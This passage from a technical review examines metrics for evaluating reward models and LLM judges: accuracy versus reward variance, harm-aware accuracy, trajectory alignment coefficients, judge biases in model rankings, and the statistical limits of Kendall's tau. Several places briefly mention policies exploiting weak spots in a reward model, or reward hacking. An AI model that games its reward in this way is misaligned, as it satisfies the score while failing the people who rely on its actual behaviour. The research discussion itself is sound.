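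The choice of pairs had a clearer effect. Wen and colleagues sorted responses by true reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted PPO results best on pairs of a high-ranked and a mid-ranked response. It predicted best-of-n results best on pairs of a mid-ranked and a low-ranked response. They suggest that PPO changes the policy more than best-of-n does, so the policy ends up writing responses like those near the top of the original ranking, and the reward model has to order those correctly.

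The best-of-n half of that result is odd, because selection from 1,280 responses depends on the top of the ranking. Perhaps the ten reward models had random errors throughout their rankings. Pairs from anywhere in the ranking would then reflect the same underlying quality, and the most useful pairs would be those that measure it with the least noise. Reward models with a fault only at the top might well produce a different result.

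Test prompts should resemble the prompts the policy will face, at least for best-of-n. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths, while accuracy on other subjects had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34 with those results. Under PPO, accuracy on maths had a correlation of only 0.15 with results on maths, perhaps because training on all the subjects at once mixes their effects.

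*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models adapt to individual users, also reports that scores on its chosen test cases correlate more strongly with the results of both best-of-n and PPO than scores on other benchmarks do.

### Scores that are too close together

PPO and GRPO belong to a family of training algorithms called policy gradient methods. They make responses that score above the policy's current average more likely and the others less likely. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number per response, the push on response y is

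π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, r(y) is its score, and V is the policy's average score. If all the likely responses score close to V, the policy hardly moves, however well the reward model orders them.

Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the average of (r(y) − V)² over the responses the policy writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn responses. Accuracy depends on the sign of that difference, while reward variance depends on its size, so neither determines the other. For example, four equally likely responses with scores of 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6 have a variance of 0.2. Dividing every score by 10 keeps the order the same but reduces the variance to 0.002.

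Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so a variance a thousand times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training take arbitrarily long, while one with an accuracy of at most 2/n, where n is the number of possible responses, can teach quickly. The best-first ranking from the last section has exactly that accuracy, because it puts the best response on top and reverses the rest. If the top score is also far above all the others, training quickly concentrates on that one response. The time required is still inversely proportional to the probability of that response at the start, so the policy must already write it now and then.

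The comparison of the two reward models assumes the simplified policy and exact calculations in place of samples. Razin and colleagues therefore tested it on a real language model, Pythia-2.8B, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs, from only the policy's own responses to only responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth from the true reward itself by squeezing its scores together without changing their order. They then put all the scores on a common scale:

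| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own pairs | 0.660 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.656 | 0.732 | 0.616 |
| 50% | 0.640 | 0.758 | 0.555 |
| 25% | 0.616 | 0.754 | 0.438 |
| 0% | 0.587 | 0.762 | 0.314 |
| Squeezed true reward | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.111 |
| True reward | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.256 |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. Even training on the unsqueezed true reward, which has lower variance than all five trained models, raised the true reward more slowly at first than training on one of the imperfect models.

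After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 for accuracy on the dataset's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These correlations cover only six reward models, and the squeezed one strongly influences them. Accuracy on the policy's own responses ranks the five trained models in the same order as reward variance does, so an evaluator could have used it in place of variance for those five. Accuracy on the dataset's responses nearly reverses that order, which choosing better pairs would fix. Accuracy can't reveal the problem with the squeezed reward on any set of pairs, because that reward orders every pair correctly.

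Wen and colleagues found less benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. They used responses from four language models, and the policy's own gave the highest correlation for PPO, 0.65, but the lowest for best-of-n. The two studies may disagree because all ten of Wen and colleagues' reward models learned from the same mixture of responses, so none had a special advantage on the policy's own.

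Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises their variance but doesn't solve the problem. Training estimates the direction of improvement from a sample of responses, and the multiplication also amplifies the noise in that estimate. Rescaling the scores didn't change the pattern in preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest benchmark score, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in the scores it assigned, but the true reward didn't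 rise correspondingly.

High variance can't replace accuracy. Razin and colleagues caution that more accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking. In their experiments, training long enough with an imperfect reward model made the true reward level off early and sometimes fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to change less to reach a given true reward. The advantage of high variance applies mainly to short training runs, which are common. For best-of-n selection, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

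### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that for policy gradient training some errors don't matter and others even help. They sort errors by their effect on the policy:

- An error is harmful if a bad response gets the top score, which invites reward hacking. It can also be harmful if a bad but common response gets a middling score above the policy's average, because the policy may get stuck on it.
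- An error is usually benign if the wrong score is below the policy's average, since training makes the response rarer anyway. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes are benign too, at least in short training runs.
- An error can be beneficial if a mediocre response gets a low score.

The beneficial case follows from the formula for the push on a response. Suppose the policy produces the best response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time, and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the push is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 on the best response and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 on the mediocre one. Training therefore promotes the mediocre response much faster. Once the policy produces it nearly all the time, the best response has become rarer and its reward exceeds the average by only 0.2, so progress almost stops.

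If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, the average reward falls to −0.98. The push on the best response rises to 0.020, the push on the mediocre one becomes slightly negative, and training moves directly toward the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start. This error would worsen the reward model's inversion count even though it speeds up training. Moving the second-best of 100 responses to the bottom, for example, adds 98 inversions.

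The same mechanism affects rewards that a program computes. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. If the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that met both sometimes let it learn both. Half credit caused little trouble when the constraints were initially about equally hard.

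Without the true rewards, an evaluator can't sort errors exactly, so Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which forgives one recognisable kind. A test prompt with one preferred response and one or more rejected ones counts as correct if

highest rejected score < the larger of (preferred score, V)

where V is the average score of the policy's own responses to that prompt. With V = 0.5, a preferred response at 0.1 and a rejected one at 0.3 count as correct, because training would discourage both. A rejected response at 0.7 would count as an error.

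This measure uses more than the order of the test responses, since V depends on the policy and on the sizes of the scores. But if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average, the reward model gets full marks even if it ranks the preferred response last. The rejected responses could easily all score that low when the test responses come from much weaker language models than the policy.

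Shang and colleagues trained four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models each, three times per combination. ArmoRM's scores again served as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy led to a smaller loss of performance. But the correlations were all below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to generate didn't help consistently.

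With only 13 reward models, unrelated quantities would have a correlation stronger than 0.4, positive or negative, about one time in six. The result for any single language model is therefore weak evidence. However, harm-aware accuracy also did better with a second dataset, a different true reward and a GPT model as the judge.

The correlations are lower than those Wen and colleagues found, probably because the 13 reward models differ in more than the amount of random error. Shang and colleagues see two obstacles to prediction. The first is that benchmarks often lack the relevant prompts and responses. In their experiments, accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the outcome markedly less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts. Better test data can reduce this problem. The second obstacle is that rankings contain only coarse information about the true reward, which probably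 limits any measure built on them.

### Rewards for robots and games

Engineers who train robots or game-playing agents often write the reward by hand, as a formula that scores each step. The score of a whole run, or trajectory, is the sum of its step scores, usually with less weight on later steps. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates such a formula with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. This is tau-b between a person's preferences over pairs of runs and the order of those runs by total score, so it needs no ground-truth reward.

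Their driving example shows why ordering single outcomes correctly isn't enough. A reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. This order is right, so tau over the three outcomes is 1. But a policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, more than the 0 for staying parked. If the car's owner would rather leave it parked, the wrong policy gets the higher average reward. The crash score would have to be below −90 to correct this, and comparing the three outcomes with each other doesn't reveal the problem.

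The coefficient can detect this error because it can also be computed from comparisons between policies, each treated as a distribution over runs. With the risky policy as a fourth item, one of the six pairs is in the wrong order and tau falls to 0.67. The coefficient still uses only the order of the items, but the order of policies by average score depends on the sizes of the scores for individual runs. However, comparing policies requires someone to judge whole patterns of behaviour instead of single runs.

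Some harmless changes to the reward also leave the coefficient unchanged. Engineers often speed up training with potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor for later steps. Over an endless run, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. The total rewards of all runs from the same start therefore shift by the same amount, just as adding a constant for a prompt shifts the scores of all responses to it equally.

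In a study with 11 practitioners, seeing the coefficient made them 41% more likely to choose a reward that trained a good policy. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning eight weights in the reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained with the resulting rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The groups had only six and five people, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Both groups could already see the total score of each run in 15 labelled pairs, and the coefficient only summarised that information in one number.

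The 2026 paper also trains reward models to maximise a smooth version of tau. For each pair, let Δ be the preferred run's score minus the other's. The loss is

1 − tanh(αΔ)

where a large α brings the result close to tau itself. This loss never exceeds 2, whereas the usual Bradley-Terry loss is about 10 for a pair that the model gets wrong by 10 points. Mislabelled pairs therefore have less influence, but so do correctly labelled pairs that the model gets badly wrong. On three standard control tasks the resulting reward models matched or beat those trained in the usual way, and in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 they captured different driving styles more distinctly.

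Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, argue that pairwise preferences are too coarse. Their measure, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), starts from recorded runs by an expert and by a weaker policy. An algorithm builds a series of policies that improve step by step from the weaker one to the expert. The score is Spearman's correlation between this order and the order of the policies' average rewards. Wang and colleagues tested five rewards of known quality on a grid puzzle with a locked door and on a simulated running robot:

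| Reward | Puzzle: trajectory alignment | Puzzle: PPAC | Robot: trajectory alignment | Robot: PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a side goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a side goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant (puzzle) or random (robot) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

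The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient gives a perfect score even to a reward with a large distracting bonus, because every pair matched an expert's run with one by a clearly weaker policy. A distorted reward can still rank such pairs correctly. A list of five policies contains ten pairs, some much closer in quality, so Kendall's tau over the same list should also separate the good rewards from the distorted ones.

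Wang and colleagues built the five rewards to have a known order of quality and didn't train new policies with them, so the table shows that PPAC detects distortions but doesn't test how well it predicts the outcome of training. They also note that a high score is reliable only for situations that the recorded runs cover. An agent in training may reach other situations.

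## Why can a judge that is often wrong still rank language models well?

A judge here is either a reward model or a language model that compares responses on request. Researchers use judges to rank language models because human votes are slow and expensive to collect. A judge can pick the worse response in a third of comparisons and still put the models in nearly the right order, because its errors on single responses mostly cancel out if they affect all the models alike. A steady bias for or against one model doesn't cancel out, and more data only makes the resulting mistake more certain.

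### Twenty models, 190 pairs

Frick and colleagues report both accuracy and tau for every judge in PPE, but the two figures describe different things. Accuracy is the share of human votes on single responses that the judge agrees with. For tau, they add up the judge's choices for each of the 20 language models that wrote the responses, rank the models, and compare the result with the ranking from human votes. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so the number of inversions is 95 × (1 − tau):

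| Judge | Accuracy on responses | Tau on models | Inversions | Model pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | 67.3% | 0.884 | 11 | 94% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.821 | 17 | 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, Arena-Hard prompt | 65.7% | 0.905 | 9 | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval prompt | 65.3% | 0.716 | 27 | 86% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.568 | 41 | 78% |
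| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 0.295 | 67 | 65% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.516 | 46 | 76% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.842 | 15 | 92% |

The identity tau = 2A − 1 still holds if A is the last column, but it doesn't connect tau with accuracy on responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the AlpacaEval prompt agree with voters almost equally often, but Claude makes three times as many inversions. Different instructions raise Claude's accuracy by only two points but cut its inversions from 27 to 11. The Skywork model has the lowest accuracy of all 29 judges, yet it ranks the language models slightly better than Athene-RM-70B, which is ten points more accurate.

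### What averaging removes

Suppose language model X truly beats model Y in 60% of comparisons, and a judge errs at random in 35% of them. The judge then prefers X in

0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53%

of comparisons. X's lead over an even split has shrunk from ten points to three, but X is still ahead. With 1,000 comparisons the standard error is 1.6 points, so X comes out ahead about 97% of the time. An error-free judge would need less than a tenth as many comparisons for the same certainty.

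Now suppose the judge also has a steady bias that takes five points off X's win rate, leaving 48%:

| Comparisons | Right order, random errors only | Right order, with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

The biased judge can be just as accurate as the other one. Let a be the share of all comparisons in which the judge wrongly picks Y, and b the share in which it wrongly picks X. Then

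accuracy = 1 − (a + b)

X's observed win rate = X's true win rate − (a − b)

The judge with random errors has a = 0.21 and b = 0.14. A judge with a = 0.235 and b = 0.115 is also right 65% of the time, but it gives X a win rate of 48%. Accuracy depends on a + b, while the order of the models depends on a − b. This is probably why judges with similar accuracy in PPE have such different taus.

A judge that is right 89% of the time still reverses the order in the extreme case where every error goes against X, because X's win rate falls to 49%. At the other extreme, a judge might recognise X's writing and always pick it. This judge would be right in only 60% of comparisons, but it would rank X above Y every time. It would be useless for choosing between two responses by X.

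*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) examined judges on maths problems that one of two language models got right and the other got wrong. The judges' accuracy closely followed the difference in ability between the two models, with an r² above 0.78, and the paper infers that judges favour answers from the stronger model. This bias causes errors when the weaker model is right, but it helps place the stronger model higher in the overall ranking.

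A judge that makes mistakes can still rank models correctly if responses are simply right or wrong and it treats all models equally. Suppose it accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. A model that is right with probability q then gets an average score of f + (s − f)q, which rises with q as long as s is larger than f. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that this guarantee fails with three or more grades.

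For example, suppose the grades are 0 for bad, 1 for adequate and 2 for excellent. Model X always writes adequate answers, so its true average is 1. Model Y writes excellent answers 40% of the time and bad ones otherwise, so its true average is 0.8. If the judge grades four in five adequate answers as bad, whichever model wrote them, and makes no other errors, X's average falls to 0.2 and Y's stays at 0.8. The judge then wrongly ranks Y above X.

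### Which figure predicted the results of training?

Frick and colleagues also tested whether PPE scores predict the results of training with a reward model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a language model more likely to write the preferred response in each pair and less likely to write the rejected one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored them. Each reward model's highest-scoring response to a prompt became the preferred response. For the rejected response, the researchers picked a random place in the ranking and took the response at that place from each reward model's ranking.

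Nine copies of Llama, each trained on one of the sets of pairs, were put on Chatbot Arena. After 12,190 votes, the copy trained with Athene-RM-70B had the highest rating, 1216, and the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had the lowest, 1172. With a gap of 44 points, the better model wins about 56% of the time. The original Llama had a rating of 1178, so four of the nine reward models gave no measurable improvement.

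Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of these ratings, while model-level tau and Spearman's correlation barely predicted them. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation with the final rating is 0.71 for accuracy and 0.06 for tau. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest tau of the nine reward models but led to one of the worst models. Excluding that reward model changes the correlations to 0.65 for accuracy and 0.27 for tau, so it accounts for part of the gap.

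Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy predicts better because it measures preferences pair by pair, as training uses them, whereas tau first adds them up for each model. Another reason may be that the same language model wrote all 16 responses to a prompt in this experiment, so a reward model gained nothing from recognising the style of stronger models. That skill raises tau on a list of 20 models. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a blog post about PPE, concludes that accuracy may suit training and rank correlation may suit comparing models.

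Nine reward models are too few for a reliable comparison between accuracy and tau. Their 95% intervals, 0.08 to 0.93 for accuracy and −0.63 to 0.70 for tau, overlap widely. The experiment also used only one starting model and one training method, DPO, which learns from responses written before training starts. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO, which keeps producing new responses during training, may require different qualities in a reward model.

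They also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories, such as maths or coding, predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They argue that a policy can exploit any weak spot during training. This is plausible, but with nine data points, the best of several ways to summarise the categories will correlate well partly by chance.

### Judges with favourites

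Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of judges as rankers in *JuStRank*. They used 48 judges to evaluate the responses of 63 language models to 500 prompts, and compared each judge's ranking of the models with Chatbot Arena's. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reached a tau of 0.83. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B reached 0.82, although it is far smaller and is closely related to the model that scored a false sentence about Schrödinger's cat above a true one. Judges with higher accuracy on RewardBench were not always better at ranking models.

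Gera and colleagues then measured each judge's bias toward each language model, which is the difference between the model's win rate according to the judge and its win rate according to voters. The more a judge's bias varied from model to model, the lower its tau tended to be (r = −0.56). Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often putting it first, and underrated GPT-4-0613, which voters ranked 27th but which had a median rank of 38th among the judges.

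The other trait is decisiveness. When voters preferred one model to another about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. Random errors would have moved that rate towards 50%. Decisive judges had higher taus (r = 0.55), and they need fewer comparisons to separate two models. Their win rates may be more extreme because they recognise strong models by style, or because the voters disagree among themselves. Both correlations are based on fewer than 48 independent cases, because 40 of the 48 judges were ten language models, each prompted in four ways.

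A smaller but more recent study shows when a bias damages the ranking. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine language models. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement with the human votes, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column gives the number of points by which a judge's average score for Anthropic's models exceeded the voters':

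| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Inversions among 36 pairs | Bias towards Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | −11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | +7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | +10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | +25 |

The judges Haiku and Opus have biases of about the same size in opposite directions, but Opus makes three times as many inversions. Voters ranked the three Anthropic models last. Haiku's bias against these models barely changed the order because they were already at the bottom, while Opus's bias in their favor raised Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth. A bias that agrees with the true order makes a judge more decisive, and only a bias against that order causes inversions.

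These figures measure agreement with voters, who may reward the wrong things. GPT-6 Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which could explain its poor result. Nine models are so few that random errors alone could produce any of the five taus. The evidence for systematic error is the consistent preferences for particular companies' models.

More verdicts helped only the judges whose biases did no harm. Han and Kim examined the 23 pairs of models on which voters had a clear preference. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably reproduced the voters' choice on 22 of these pairs, whereas eight pairs needed at least 50 human votes. Either judge's verdict was evidently less noisy than one person's vote, so some of a judge's apparent errors on single responses are noise in the labels. GPT-6 Luna failed to reach the voters' choice on 16 pairs with any number of verdicts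 tested, up to 100.

A second judge helps to expose a bad one. GPT-6 Luna reached a statistically significant verdict on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on seven. When Han and Kim kept only the verdicts on which Luna and Haiku agreed, seven of eight were right, but the other 15 pairs had no verdict. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were both wrong on the same one, so comparing them would not have revealed the mistake. Han and Kim recommend checking a judge against a small set of human labels.

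In search, a shared bias has reversed a ranking. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared search systems built on language models with "oracle" rankings. Human judgments placed the oracles above all of these systems, but the language-model judges placed every system above the oracles.

### Segments and systems in translation

Translation researchers have long distinguished between the two levels. A segment is a passage, usually a sentence, and a system is a translation program. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) uses Kendall's tau for segments and a form of pairwise accuracy for systems, following a current competition. PPE does the reverse. Readers therefore can't tell from a measure's name whether a score is about single outputs or whole models.

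Lavie and colleagues found a similar split in the 2025 competition. Large language models did well at ranking systems, but older metrics that compare each translation with a human one beat them on individual segments.

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), which proposed pairwise accuracy for comparing translation systems, warned that a scorer can get a close pair right by luck, so it also calculated accuracy without the pairs on which human scores showed no significant difference. Soft pairwise accuracy keeps all pairs. For each pair, Thompson and colleagues compute

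credit = 1 − |p_human − p_scorer|

where each p comes from a random-swap test like the one for comparing two reward models. A p near 0 means strong evidence that the first system is better, a p near 1 means strong evidence for the second, and 0.5 means no evidence either way.

Suppose the human scores give p = 0.45 and a scorer gives 0.55. Plain accuracy counts this as an error, but the soft version gives a credit of 0.90 because neither set of scores is strong evidence that one system is better. If the human scores give 0.01 and the scorer gives 0.99, the credit is only 0.02. A scorer with a steady bias against a good system ends up in the second case once there are enough segments. When Thompson and colleagues left out some systems, the soft version changed less than plain accuracy. It also detected 31% more significant differences between scorers.

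System-level scores are now high. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.924 for the best entry in the 2026 competition and 0.920 for its own scorer. These figures can't be converted to tau because the credit for each pair can take any value from 0 to 1.

### How high can tau go?

Even an unbiased judge can't reach a tau of 1 if the test is too small to separate the models. Zouhar and colleagues use a normal distribution to estimate the chance P that a test puts two models in the right order:

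P = Φ(gap / √(σ_a²/n_a + σ_b²/n_b))

The gap is the difference between the models' average scores, σ² is the variance of a model's scores on single items, and n is the number of items. The ranking provably converges to the true one as n grows if the items arrive in an unbiased order and every model keeps a minimum chance of selection.

If two models answer 70% and 72% of 899 questions correctly and their errors are independent, the probability P of ranking them in the right order is about 0.83. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a knowledge test of that length, therefore warns that its scores can't separate models less than about two points apart.

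The expected tau between a judge's ranking and the true order is the average of 2P − 1 over all pairs of models, or 0.8 if P is 0.9 for every pair. However, the reference is usually another finite sample, such as a set of human votes. If two independent tests each order a pair correctly with probability P, they agree on it with probability P² + (1 − P)². The expected tau between them is then the average of (2P − 1)², or 0.64 in this example. A judge that makes no errors could therefore get a mediocre tau because both its test and the human reference are small. *STRABLE* (2026) derives the expected tau between two benchmarks of equal size and shows that it approaches 1 as they grow, faster if the models are far apart and the scores have little noise.

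Some published checks of stability are too optimistic. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* repeatedly drew half of its questions at random and found an average tau of 0.89 with the full test's ranking of the top ten models. Each half is part of the full test, so two separate sets of questions would agree less. A different kind of question can change the order much more, and adding questions of the original kind would not reveal this. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) found that models at the top of a multiple-choice test on Hinduism could drop almost to the bottom when they had to complete passages on the subject instead.

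Repeating the same judgments doesn't make up for having too few prompts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran judges ten times on identical responses, with settings meant to make their verdicts repeatable. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts anyway, but these changes mostly averaged out, and the same models stayed at the top. Still, four to six of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking of ten models were too close to call, mainly because the tests had too few prompts. Changing the judge had a larger effect. Tau between Gemini and two Claude Sonnet judges was 0.42 to 0.64 on one test, which means they ordered 8 to 13 of the 45 pairs of models differently. A length limit had cut off some of the responses, which affected these figures.

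A tau can also be higher than label noise would predict. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD, a benchmark for programs that turn questions into database queries. Its public development set has many faulty labels. Given that noise, the expected tau between the top 30 programs' rankings on the development set and on the hidden test set was about 0.41, but the actual tau was 0.664. One explanation is that both sets contain the same kinds of mistakes, so programs that fit those mistakes do well on both. The paper also says it may have overestimated the noise.
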